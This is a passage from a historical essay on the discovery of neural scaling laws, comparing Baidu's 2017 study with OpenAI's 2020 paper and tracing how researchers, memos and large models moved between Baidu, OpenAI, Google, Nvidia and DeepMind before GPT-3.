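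Both papers cite Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who in 2001 studied confusion set disambiguation, the task of choosing between easily confused words such as "to", "two" and "too". They trained several kinds of program on increasingly large parts of a billion-word text. Hestness and colleagues describe the method as similar to their own and think the results look like a power law. They also estimate that two of the programs grew in size with the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.72, close to the 0.69 they found for neural networks sixteen years later.

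Several months before Baidu's publication, Sun and colleagues studied image recognition with a very large data set and also found that more training data helped, but they concluded that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The Baidu paper calls this conclusion curious. The pattern they saw was much the same as Baidu's, and a logarithm and a power law are hard to tell apart over a limited range. The two formulas differ over a long extrapolation, because each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy under a logarithm and removes the same fraction of the remaining error under a power law.

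The Baidu paper cites Deep Speech 2, an earlier paper on the laboratory's own speech system, as evidence that errors fall as a power law when data increases. Amodei is listed first on that paper, and Diamos is also an author. The names are alphabetical, so their order is little evidence of who noticed the pattern. Even so, Amodei's co-authorship complicates the dispute between the companies and any claim that Baidu found the pattern before he did.

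Kaplan and colleagues discuss Baidu's 2017 study and a 2019 follow-up near the end of their paper, calling them "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature" and noting the disagreement over how fast data should grow. So OpenAI did not conceal the earlier work, and described it generously. But it described Baidu's subject as the relation between model size and data, although Baidu's main result was the power law in data. In the same section, OpenAI credits only "some early" work, including Banko and Brill's, with finding power laws between performance and data set size. A reader who knew only the OpenAI paper could easily miss that Baidu had measured the same law for language models, with exponents of the same order.

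OpenAI also cites Rosenfeld and colleagues, who had fitted error to model size and data size together in September 2019. It says that they fit a similar formula on a variety of data sets and, in a footnote, that their work appeared after OpenAI had completed its own. If so, the joint formula was a multiple discovery, which two groups reached separately within a few months of each other. The footnote is the only evidence for the order, though Anthropic's later dating of the scaling laws to 2019 is consistent with it. Rosenfeld and colleagues covered images as well as language, so their study was not simply a smaller version of OpenAI's.

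### Patinkin's test

Don Patinkin proposed his central-message test in 1983 to assess claims that others had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment. A central message is one that the author announces prominently, repeats and builds on. A correct remark in passing does not count, since an author who had understood its importance would have made more of it.

The test rules out some of the weaker claims to have discovered scaling. Deep Speech 2, for example, was about building a speech recogniser, and its learning curve was one result among many. Baidu's 2017 paper passes the test if the discovery is that error falls predictably with scale. Its title, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, states that finding, and the abstract, introduction and conclusion all repeat it.

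OpenAI passes as well, and its paper opens with the same kind of result. The messages part ways when each team explains what its result is for. Hestness and colleagues list several uses:

- finding mistakes in a training run, since a model that departs from the line probably has a fault;
- setting accuracy targets for new designs and testing those designs cheaply on small data sets;
- deciding whether to collect more data;
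- planning chips and computer systems.

Baidu's 2017 paper, "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically", describes more data and computing as a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs, which depends on "unreliable epiphany". The Baidu researchers also hoped that someone would escape the power law altogether. For language, they wrote that the possible gains would be immense if researchers knew how to make the slope steeper.

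The exponents Kaplan and colleagues found were hardly more encouraging than Baidu's. By their law, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters, if text is plentiful, or about a million times the compute. Baidu's researchers saw such slow improvement as a reason to look for a better curve, but Kaplan and colleagues accepted it and planned for much bigger models. They expected larger language models to continue to perform better, and ended their paper by discussing ways to train very large ones across many chips.

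By Patinkin's standard, Baidu and OpenAI therefore share credit for discovering that performance improves predictably with scale, and OpenAI alone gets credit for the claim that a growing compute budget should go mainly into larger language models. But the second claim was partly wrong. DeepMind's result supports building larger models as compute grows, but not favouring them so heavily over data. Patinkin's standard can't account for this error because it tests only what a paper emphasises.

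The finding can also be defined to favor either side. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size and data. By that definition, the discovery starts with OpenAI, and Baidu is a precursor. Diamos's claim relies on a broader definition, in which a scaling law is any reliable curve relating error to scale. But that definition also includes earlier work by Banko and Brill and the Bell Laboratories team, so Baidu would not be first.

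### Credit for each part

Treating the five parts of the scaling insight separately avoids choosing one definition. The mild belief that scale helps did not originate with either laboratory, and Baidu's researchers themselves described it as common. Neither paper reports the bolder scaling hypothesis as a finding. OpenAI came nearer to it, suggesting that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", but presented this as something to investigate, along with whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

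The measurement of scaling laws was a multiple discovery. Bell Laboratories was the first to extrapolate learning curves in neural networks. Baidu deserves credit for showing that the same form held across four fields and several architectures, including language models. OpenAI extended the measurement to transformers and a much wider range of model sizes, and Rosenfeld and colleagues arrived at a similar joint formula at about the same time. OpenAI also has the earliest claim that has come up to the law relating loss to compute, but its advance over Baidu may have been small, since the exponents in Baidu's paper were enough to derive a crude version.

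OpenAI published the first rule for allocating compute. DeepMind set out to check and replace it, and published the first rule that has lasted, so the two laboratories did not make the same discovery independently. Still, DeepMind's check and the rising expense of large runs make it likely that someone would have found the error in the first rule, whoever had published it.

Neither paper involved training a giant model. Baidu's 50 years of chip time was a serious commitment for a research project in 2017, but the machine Microsoft later built for OpenAI, with ten thousand newer chips, could provide as much in under two days. The decision to train GPT-3 on that machine needs a separate explanation, especially since Amodei argued for it in 2019, before OpenAI had published its scaling laws.

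Both laboratories published openly, and Baidu's earlier paper weakens the complaint that the 2020 paper advertised a reliable way to speed up AI. For more than two years before the 2020 paper appeared, any company could have read in Baidu's that scaling up training data and models would probably improve accuracy by a predictable amount. OpenAI added specific advice to spend most of any new compute on a larger language model, and four months later it had GPT-3 as an example.

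## How the idea travelled between laboratories

Two laboratories finding the same law makes scaling look inevitable only if neither learned it from the other. OpenAI's 2020 paper does not meet a strict version of this condition, because it cites Baidu's study and one of its authors, Dario Amodei, had worked in the Baidu laboratory where those measurements began. How much this matters depends on what knowledge he and others took with them when they changed jobs.

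### Speech recognition at Baidu

In 2014 Baidu gave the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to research and deploy AI. According to Kantrowitz's profile in Big Technology, Amodei's application puzzled Ng's team because his background was in biology. Greg Diamos read some code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the rest of the team to hire him. Amodei started that November.

Amodei told Patel that he was lucky to be given the speech project. An academic at his stage would have needed a clever new idea, but he only had to reduce errors and had plenty of recordings and chips. So he tried larger models, more data and longer training. He did not know the consistent results were unusual, and called it "beginner's luck".

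The best evidence from the time is the paper on the laboratory's second speech system. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, reported that they had made training seven times faster, so that experiments which used to take weeks took days. They trained a model with 68 million parameters on random portions of their English recordings and counted the words it got wrong:

| Hours of speech | Errors, ordinary recordings | Errors, noisy recordings |
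|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

They described this as a power law in which ten times the data cuts errors by about 40 per cent, but their figures fit that only roughly. On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53 per cent and the second by 39, whereas a true power law would have given the same percentage cut both times. The gains may have shrunk because the model stayed the same size. In a separate test, the team enlarged its models from 18 million to 100 million parameters, and the error rate on ordinary recordings fell from 10.6 to 7.8 per cent.

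A rough version of the finding was in print by December 2015. Amodei and colleagues concluded that "a speech system will continue to improve with more labeled training data". They also suspected that recording a wider variety of speakers and settings mattered as much as adding hours. Their prediction was about speech, which fits Amodei's recollection that he did not yet think the pattern was general.

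### Diamos's account

In Nutanix's podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), Diamos credits the first plot to Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team. By his account, Engel ran sweeps, training the system repeatedly with different settings, and one sweep seemed to show a simple relationship between the quality of the system, the amount of data and the size of the model.

After the speech project succeeded, Diamos took over a group of about 40 researchers and set them to work on Engel's plot because it was the most interesting thing he had seen. The group spent about a year testing the result on other tasks to try to make it fail. One of these was language modelling, which the laboratory used at the time "basically as a spell check" for speech. The result held, and the work became the paper by Hestness and colleagues.

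Diamos says that Amodei "really got it", meaning he saw what the result implied, and "went on to put it into GPT-2". But Amodei probably missed most or all of the year of checking. He spent ten months at Google before joining OpenAI in 2016, so he must have left Baidu by early that year, almost two years before the paper came out. He could take the speech results with him, but he would have had to read or hear about the rest.

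Amodei told Patel about his own experiments and did not mention Engel's plot, while Diamos does not describe any experiments by Amodei. Both men could still be right, because *Deep Speech 2* has 34 authors, including Engel and Amodei, and several people could have noticed the same pattern in the same training runs.

Diamos now calls the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and says the team understood its implications. The 2017 paper gives practical advice for engineers but shows little sign of this. Y Combinator (2017) interviewed the laboratory's director, Adam Coates, that August, and the host introduced the laboratory as a place that developed AI technologies to affect at least 100 million people. By then, Amodei had moved to a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI. People at the two companies could reasonably see different uses for the same curve.

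Kantrowitz writes that success eventually undid the laboratory, as factions within Baidu fought over its technology and interference from China led many of its researchers to leave. He says the team was already crumbling when Elon Musk invited Amodei to the dinner that led to OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015. But the laboratory still had a director and was publishing important work in 2017, so the decline must have been slower than his account suggests.

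### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Just before OpenAI began, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, whose remark about models wanting to learn impressed him strongly. At OpenAI he saw the same pattern in the Dota 2 project and in robotics. He thought the trend was visible within the robotics data they had, though many people considered the field a counterexample because data was so scarce. When Patel asked why he had drawn a conclusion that others had not, Amodei said that he did not know, that he had been obsessed with that direction, and that "it may just have been random".

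He set out his view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei* (2026), he said it argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things do. He thinks he listed seven:

1. the amount of compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. the length of training;
5. a goal that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or winning a game;
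6. and 7. two technical conditions that keep the numbers in the network stable during training.

The document covered AI in general, not just language models. He describes it as stating the scaling hypothesis without giving a formula for predicting loss.

The date of Amodei's document is uncertain. He told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He added that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a similar essay, "The Bitter Lesson", a couple of years later. Sutton's essay appeared in March 2019, which roughly fits if Amodei wrote his document in 2017. If he wrote it after the release of GPT-1, Sutton's essay followed at most nine months later.

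Amodei is most likely remembering when people inside OpenAI first saw GPT-1's results. He also said he first saw them in 2017 in Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, the November 2024 podcast that set off the debate about Baidu. The difference of a few months matters because a document from mid-2017 would predate Baidu's paper, whereas by the summer of 2018 that paper had been available to anyone at OpenAI for half a year.

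His other dates do not agree either. In 2023 he told Patel that he had formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. Asked in a16z's *Improving AI* what had made him so confident in scaling laws, he named GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 he said he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" and thought then that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance it would lead where he hoped. These remarks are consistent if he noticed a pattern in speech, came to believe it was general, and then saw strong evidence for it in language. But a reader of only one interview could date his insight anywhere between 2014 and 2019.

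Diamos's memory has similar problems. He says the Baidu paper came out in 2016, a year too early. He also says that he came to understand why the result holds and that a theoretical explanation exists, but the paper described the measured exponents as unexplained. He may have learned of an explanation later. Neither man has any obvious reason to get these dates wrong. People misplace events by a year or two, which is as long as many of the gaps in this dispute, so published papers are much better evidence of who knew what, and when.

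### Where Baidu's researchers went

OpenAI's language team knew of Baidu's 2017 measurements at least eleven months before OpenAI published its scaling laws. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), cites Baidu's study as a thorough analysis of how performance changes with model size and data. It says that its own results, though much noisier, "suggest similar trends" and that these continue beyond a billion parameters.

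Two of the paper's six authors, Amodei and Rewon Child, had also worked at the Baidu laboratory. While there, Child co-wrote *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) with Battenberg, Chen and colleagues. Child and Amodei then co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, which had ten authors.

Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote Baidu's 2017 study with eight others, also moved to OpenAI. Jun was a co-author of the company's second large scaling-law paper, published in October 2020, which extended the laws from language to images, video and mathematics. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were also co-authors.

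Sharan Narang, who co-wrote both *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 study, moved to Google. Narang and Yanqi Zhou, who had also co-written the 2017 study, helped write Google's 2019 paper on T5, a family of language models with up to 11 billion parameters. Narang was later the second author of the 2022 paper on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

The overlap is greatest at Nvidia, which trained Megatron-LM, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, in 2019. Four of the six people who wrote its paper had co-written one of the two Baidu papers. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper also shares an author with *Deep Speech 2*.

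| Researcher | Baidu paper | Later work on large models |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | *Deep Speech 2*, 2015 | GPT-2, OpenAI's scaling laws, GPT-3 |
| Rewon Child | Speech paper, 2017 | GPT-2, OpenAI's scaling laws |
| Heewoo Jun | Scaling study, 2017 | OpenAI's second scaling-law paper |
| Sharan Narang | *Deep Speech 2* and scaling study | T5 and PaLM at Google |
| Yanqi Zhou | Scaling study, 2017 | T5 at Google |
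| Mostofa Patwary | Scaling study, 2017 | Megatron-LM at Nvidia |
| Jared Casper, Bryan Catanzaro, Patrick LeGresley | *Deep Speech 2*, 2015 | Megatron-LM at Nvidia |
| Erich Elsen | *Deep Speech 2*, 2015 | Chinchilla at DeepMind |

Counting OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and DeepMind as four separate discoverers of scaling would be misleading, because former members of Baidu's California laboratory had a part in the work at all four. But their shared former employer does not prove that they brought the idea with them. The Baidu team had learned to train one network across many chips, which few people could do in 2015, and any company that wanted a large model would have tried to hire them whatever they thought about scaling. Google and Nvidia could also have got the idea from OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

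### A memo at DeepMind

The idea reached DeepMind more directly. Geoffrey Irving, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI and had commented on drafts of the GPT-2 paper, joined DeepMind in October 2019. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", the idea that training on language alone could lead most or all of the way to general intelligence.

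In Hao's account, GPT-3, rather than the memo alone, convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models. She writes that Irving arrived at roughly the time commercial access to GPT-3 opened, though the two events were about eight months apart. The memo had been available for some time, then, before DeepMind acted on its advice. Irving later worked on Gopher and is the last name on the long author list of DeepMind's 2021 paper describing it.

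This makes Gopher poor evidence that DeepMind would have scaled up without OpenAI, because DeepMind had OpenAI's argument from someone who had worked there, and later OpenAI's result. The same applies to a lesser extent to other companies after June 2020. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, responded to GPT-3 by urging his division to pool its compute and train one giant model, and that Facebook researchers asked their managers for similar resources. Both requests were turned down at first, but by then nobody at either company could have arrived at the idea independently.

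The memo gives critics more reason to blame the safety-motivated researchers, since it means that OpenAI's safety team spread the case for scaling in person as well as in print. Critics do not usually include Irving in that group, but he may have done as much as any of its members to present the idea to OpenAI's main rival.

### Which discoveries were independent

OpenAI learned from Baidu's 2017 paper, so its own scaling study was not independent of Baidu's. Baidu's study is still good evidence that somebody would have measured scaling without OpenAI, because Baidu published it before OpenAI wrote its paper.

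Amodei's time at Baidu complicates this only a little, because Baidu would very likely have published much the same paper without him. If Ng's team had never hired him, Engel and Diamos would still have been there with the same recordings and chips. According to Diamos, Engel made the first plot, and a group that Amodei had probably already left did most of the work to confirm it. Diamos is only one witness, speaking several years later, but he gives Amodei a generous share of the credit, so he doesn't seem to be trying to minimize Amodei's role.

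It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without Baidu. Amodei might have learned about scale from Sutskever, who had believed in it since his work on image recognition. Hao traces OpenAI's scaling laws to a study by one of Amodei's teams of how quickly the field was increasing its use of compute, a trend people at the company called "OpenAI's Law". The team then began to look for laws that linked compute to performance. OpenAI therefore had at least two ways to arrive at the idea without Baidu, though Amodei might have been less receptive to either if he had not already seen the speech results.

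The large models that Google and Nvidia built in 2019 are weaker evidence of multiple discovery than they first appear, because the people who built them could draw on both Baidu's experience and OpenAI's example. But the models count against the view that only Amodei could have carried the idea out of Baidu. By 2019, several of his former Baidu colleagues were training some of the largest language models in the world at companies with far more chips than OpenAI.

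This shared history makes it hard to call scaling any one person's idea. Amodei shares the credit with Sutskever and Radford. He told Patel that his own part over the years was to "formalize a lot of these things and kind of put them together". The papers support that claim better than the larger one his admirers and critics make for him.

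## Who else believed in scaling and built large models before GPT-3

In November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Google researchers reported training language models more than three times its size. In January 2020, Google described a chatbot trained with between about a third and three-fifths of the compute OpenAI would use for GPT-3. Other companies clearly had the money and skill to build large models, but they may not have expected as much from scale as Amodei and Sutskever did, since a company can build a very large model just to improve its translation service.

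### What most researchers believed

Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people widely believed larger training sets and models would improve accuracy and lead to better products. They added that researchers had not yet settled whether error follows a power law in most areas of deep learning. People did not agree on how much scale helped or where the gains would stop.

Google researchers had been making a similar point for years. In 2009, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that simple methods with a lot of data usually beat elaborate methods with less. But many of the programs they had in mind counted how often words and phrases occurred, so the essay gave readers a reason to collect more text but little reason to build a giant neural network.

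By 2016, researchers held this belief about neural networks too. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) at Google Brain, then Google's main deep-learning group, titled one part of their results "Size Matters" and began it with the word "unsurprisingly". They thought a very good model of human language "will require large models, and thus large amounts of data". A year later, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), also mostly at Google Brain, opened *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* by crediting much of deep learning's success to scale in both data and model size. In support they cited, among other papers, *Deep Speech 2*, which Amodei had co-written at Baidu.

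Richard Sutton went further in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps for a while, until someone overtakes them with a simpler method and more computation. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". This is advice about which kind of method to work on, and it doesn't imply that the methods of 2019 were good enough and needed only more computation. A researcher who agreed with Sutton could reasonably have looked for a better general learning algorithm instead of scaling up the existing ones.

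Sutskever thought existing methods would go a very long way. In a 2014 conference talk on translation, he said a very big network trained on a big enough data set was guaranteed to succeed. Gwern quotes him in *The Scaling Hypothesis* on why neural networks took so long to catch on. Sutskever said the ideas already existed, but researchers lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining ideas, data and compute would work.

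### How few held the bolder belief

In 2020 Gwern thought DeepMind believed only a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis. In his account, its researchers expected to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain, including memory, exploration and planning, one at a time, inventing an algorithm for each. Each ability would need a lot of compute, but scale alone would not produce it. On this view, reaching a rat's intelligence takes many separate inventions, and going from there to a human's is mostly a matter of scale.

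This would explain why DeepMind spent heavily on some projects and not on a GPT-3. According to Gwern, its researchers were willing to pay for a very large run once they had a method that clearly scaled on a hard problem, as with the game-playing programs AlphaZero and AlphaStar. Otherwise they made gradual progress on sets of simpler games. He thought Google Brain was too focused on products for a project as speculative as GPT-3, and that it built its largest networks mainly because it expected to use them in Google Translate.

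Gwern inferred all this from publications and Twitter, so his account of his own doubts is more reliable. He was more interested in scaling than almost anyone outside the labs, but he took the results of the large models that Google, Nvidia and Microsoft built in 2019 and early 2020 as a sign that the gains were tailing off. He expected models much larger than 100 billion parameters to be hard to justify, until GPT-3 changed his mind. A manager at Google could reasonably have decided from the same results not to pay for a model ten times larger.

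The best data on opinion come from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. Only 17 per cent agreed or weakly agreed that, given all the compute and data that could come to exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in language processing. On average, respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would agree, the largest such error in the survey. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and more than 72 per cent thought the field focused too much on scale.

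The question set a high bar, because someone could believe that GPT-3 was well worth building and still doubt that scale would solve every important problem. Of the respondents, 57 per cent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. The sample was also small, at 327 people, or about 5 per cent of those who had published enough to qualify, and it included too many Americans and probably too many Twitter users. Nearly three-quarters worked in universities, so the survey shows little about the people who controlled budgets at Google.

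Even so, very few of these researchers held the bolder belief, though they had seen GPT-3 and the much larger models that followed it. It is unlikely that more did in 2019. They also overestimated support for scaling by 30 percentage points while the argument was still going on, so people who now recall that everyone believed in it may be making the same mistake.

### Google's models before GPT-2

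More than two years before OpenAI released GPT-1, Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained a language model with 1.04 billion parameters. They trained it to predict the next word on a standard collection of about 800 million words of text. It was their best single model, and it cut the loss on that test from 3.94 to 3.40. They wrote that their best models were the largest they could fit into a chip's memory. They wanted better language models mainly because these tended to improve speech recognition, translation and summarising, though they also considered the work crucial for language understanding. The people they thanked included Sutskever, who had recently left Google for OpenAI.

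The model was less impressive than its parameter count suggests. About 820 million of the parameters were in the final layer, which holds a separate set of numbers for each of almost 800,000 words. Training took three weeks on 32 chips, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations at the speed Shazeer and colleagues gave for such a model on the same type of chip. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 5,000 times as many.

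In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues reported a model with up to 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion. They used a design called a sparse mixture of experts. Part of the model consists of thousands of small networks, the experts, and another small network, the gate, chooses which of them will process each word. For an input x, the output is

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

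E₁(x) is the output of the first expert, and G₁(x) is the weight the gate gives it. The gate sets all but a few of the weights to exactly zero, and experts with zero weight don't need to be run. The largest version had 131,072 experts with about a million parameters each, and used only a few of them for each word.

In a dense model such as GPT-3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The rule of six operations per parameter per token therefore works for GPT-3 but hugely overstates the compute behind a sparse model:

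| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per word or token, without the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Google's dense model, 2016 | 1.04 billion | 151 million |
| Google's sparse model, 2017 | 137 billion | 8 million |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | about 175 billion |

By this measure, GPT-3 used about 22,000 times as much computation per token as the sparse model used per word. The sparse model also used less than the small dense model from 2016.

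The idle experts still help by giving the model more room to store what it has learned. Shazeer and colleagues trained a series of sparse models on 100 billion words of news, all with about the same computation per word. The best had 68 billion parameters, and its loss was about 0.5 lower than that of an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. The version with 137 billion did worse, and the researchers suspected this was because it used too small a fraction of the network at a time. They also found that extra parameters helped more when there was more text, a pattern that OpenAI later put into a formula for dense models.

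### Shazeer's case for size

Noam Shazeer, the first author of the 2017 paper, is probably the best example of a believer in scale outside OpenAI. He worked on most of Google's large language models in these years. He co-wrote the 2016 paper, the paper that introduced the transformer, and papers on several of the larger models that followed.

In his 2017 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that their goal was "to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus", and that more hardware should make this possible. This was a year and a half before GPT-1 came out, and the corpus would have been about three times the amount of text OpenAI later used for GPT-3. His coauthors included Jeff Dean and Geoffrey Hinton, so some of the most senior people at Google knew of the goal and put their names on the paper.

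However, Shazeer and colleagues also explained why they didn't want to reach it with a dense model. If the model and the training text grow together, the computation needed to train a dense model grows roughly with the square of the scale. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation, because ten times as many words each pass through ten times as many parameters. They thought that improvements in computing could not keep up with this, so they looked for a way to add parameters without adding much computation. OpenAI made GPT-3 a dense model and paid for the extra computation.

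The papers show what Shazeer wanted to build, but not how hard he pressed Google's managers to pay for it or what they replied. The papers' reasons for large models are mostly practical, such as better translation with less computation. They contain no prediction that a trillion parameters would bring general intelligence, though scientists often leave such hopes out of their papers. Gwern's remark that Google's researchers did not believe in scaling the way Amodei did is therefore too sweeping if it includes Shazeer, but it could still be right about the company as a whole.

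Shazeer was also the first author of *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), which came out three months before GPT-2 and describes software for splitting one model across many chips. The Google team used it to train dense transformers with up to 5 billion parameters on up to 512 processor cores. The models set records for English–French translation and on the language-modelling test Google had used in 2016.

These larger models may have attracted much less attention partly because of the text they were trained on. The language-modelling test uses a collection of separate sentences in random order, so a model trained on it can learn what makes a sentence plausible but not how one sentence leads to the next. The 2017 news text had the same limitation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on whole web pages, which contain stories, arguments and answers to questions, and then tested whether it could do tasks it had not been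 trained for. Google's model was larger, but Google was using it to improve its score on a test of a much narrower skill.

### Larger models in 2019 and 2020

After GPT-2, several companies built dense models that were larger still:

| Date | Model and company | Parameters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Doing many tasks without special training |
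| September 2019 | Megatron-LM, Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Splitting one model across many chips |
| October 2019 | T5, Google | 11 billion | Comparing ways to adapt one model to many tasks |
| January 2020 | Meena, Google | 2.6 billion | Open-ended conversation |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG, Microsoft | 17 billion | Writing answers and summaries |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 billion | Learning tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
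| June 2020 | GShard, Google | 600 billion (sparse) | Translation from many languages |

Nvidia sells the chips that most laboratories use, so it had an interest in showing that customers could train a model too large for a single chip. For T5, Google's team tried many training methods and then trained larger models with the best one. T5 usually needed extra training on examples of a task to do it well. GPT-3 could often manage with a few examples in its prompt and no further training, so it seemed like a different kind of system even to people who had followed the earlier models closely.

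Google was already spending millions of dollars on a single language research project, T5, in 2019. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of $10 million in cloud computing for the whole T5 project and $4.6 million for GPT-3's final training run. Because the T5 figure covers many experiments, it is fairer to compare it with Kantrowitz's figure of tens of millions for the whole GPT-3 project, which would make T5 somewhat cheaper.

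Microsoft's Turing-NLG was the largest dense language model outside OpenAI in February 2020. It was close in size to the 20-billion-parameter model that a more cautious OpenAI might have built after GPT-2, and a tenth the size of GPT-3.

Google published GShard about a month after the GPT-3 paper, so the work must already have been under way. The model had more than three times GPT-3's parameters, but it was another sparse mixture of experts. In comments under the blog post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) compared it with a dense translation model from the same research. The dense model had only 2.3 billion parameters but took 235.5 years of processor-core time to train, while the 600-billion-parameter sparse model took 22. By these estimates, GShard needed less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. It is good evidence that Google wanted large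 models for translation, but weak evidence that Google was about to build something like GPT-3.

Meena deserves more attention than it usually gets. It was small, but Google trained it for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores, which Alexlyzhov estimated at about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You, who keep a database of large training runs for the research group Epoch AI, list Meena as the first language model above 10²³ operations. So a few months before GPT-3, Google had trained a language model with between about a third and three-fifths of GPT-3's compute.

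Meena had 2.6 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the compute estimates imply that it processed between 6 and 12 trillion tokens in training, at least twenty times as many as GPT-3. It must have gone over the same text many times. By the ratio DeepMind worked out in 2022, a model with roughly 30 to 40 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, which leaned too far towards size, the model would have been even larger.

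Google may have had good reasons to keep Meena small, since a chatbot has to answer quickly and cheaply. But if its researchers wanted the best model for the compute, Meena was far from it. OpenAI published its first rule for dividing a compute budget in the same month that Google announced Meena, too late for Google to use it. Meena is probably the best example of what the rule added, because Google already had most of the compute for a much larger language model but apparently did not know that it should build one.

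The dense models of 2019 and early 2020 all came after GPT-2, and Rahman and colleagues describe Meena as inspired by the GPT models. Google's models of 2016 and 2017 predate GPT, so it could not have influenced them. The 5-billion-parameter transformers of 2018 came after GPT-1, but they continued work that Shazeer and his colleagues had begun well before its release.

### AlphaGo Zero used nearly as much compute

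Compute is perhaps the strongest evidence that other companies could have built GPT-3. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis that Amodei co-wrote, tracked the compute used for well-known results. That compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had used the most compute of any result tracked up to then.

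After that, the largest training runs hardly grew for years. In his post, alexlyzhov estimated that their compute had doubled about ten times in the three years before 2018, but less than once in the three years after. To stay on the earlier trend, a model would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute by 2021. Sevilla and colleagues report his finding that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

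Other estimates give slightly different ratios, mostly because people disagree about AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days and GPT-3 at 3,640, about twice as much. Some later estimates put AlphaGo Zero slightly ahead of GPT-3, in which case it held the record for training compute until the summer of 2021. Sevilla and colleagues expect most such figures to be right only to within a factor of about two, and some have been further out. Alexlyzhov's estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was more than three times too high because he had confused chips with the boards that hold several of them. If we take 1.5 as the central estimate of the ratio and allow a factor of two for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 took between 0.75 and 3 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. On any of these figures, DeepMind had carried out a training run of broadly the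 same size more than two and a half years before GPT-3.

DeepMind may also have spent more money. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, but warn that nobody outside the companies knows what they paid. The gap between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 is suspiciously large for two runs of similar size, and is probably due in part to different assumptions about prices as well as to better chips. Still, DeepMind's owner could have afforded GPT-3.

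AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 posed different engineering problems, so a company that could afford AlphaGo Zero might still be unable to train GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero spent much of its compute playing games, which many machines can do separately, whereas GPT-3 was far too large for one chip and had to be split across many that constantly exchanged results. Sevilla and colleagues mention the difficulty of building such systems as one possible reason the largest runs grew more slowly after 2016. But Google had solved much of the problem of splitting a model across chips by 2018 with Mesh-TensorFlow, and Nvidia had its own solution a year later.

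DeepMind also had a clearer reason to pay for Go. Its earlier program had beaten one of the world's best players, so the team knew the approach worked and could expect worldwide publicity for a stronger version. A giant language model offered no comparable goal. Sevilla and colleagues point out that OpenAI was able to sell access to GPT-3, which may have justified the cost, but in 2019 nobody could be sure there would be customers.

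### What other companies still lacked

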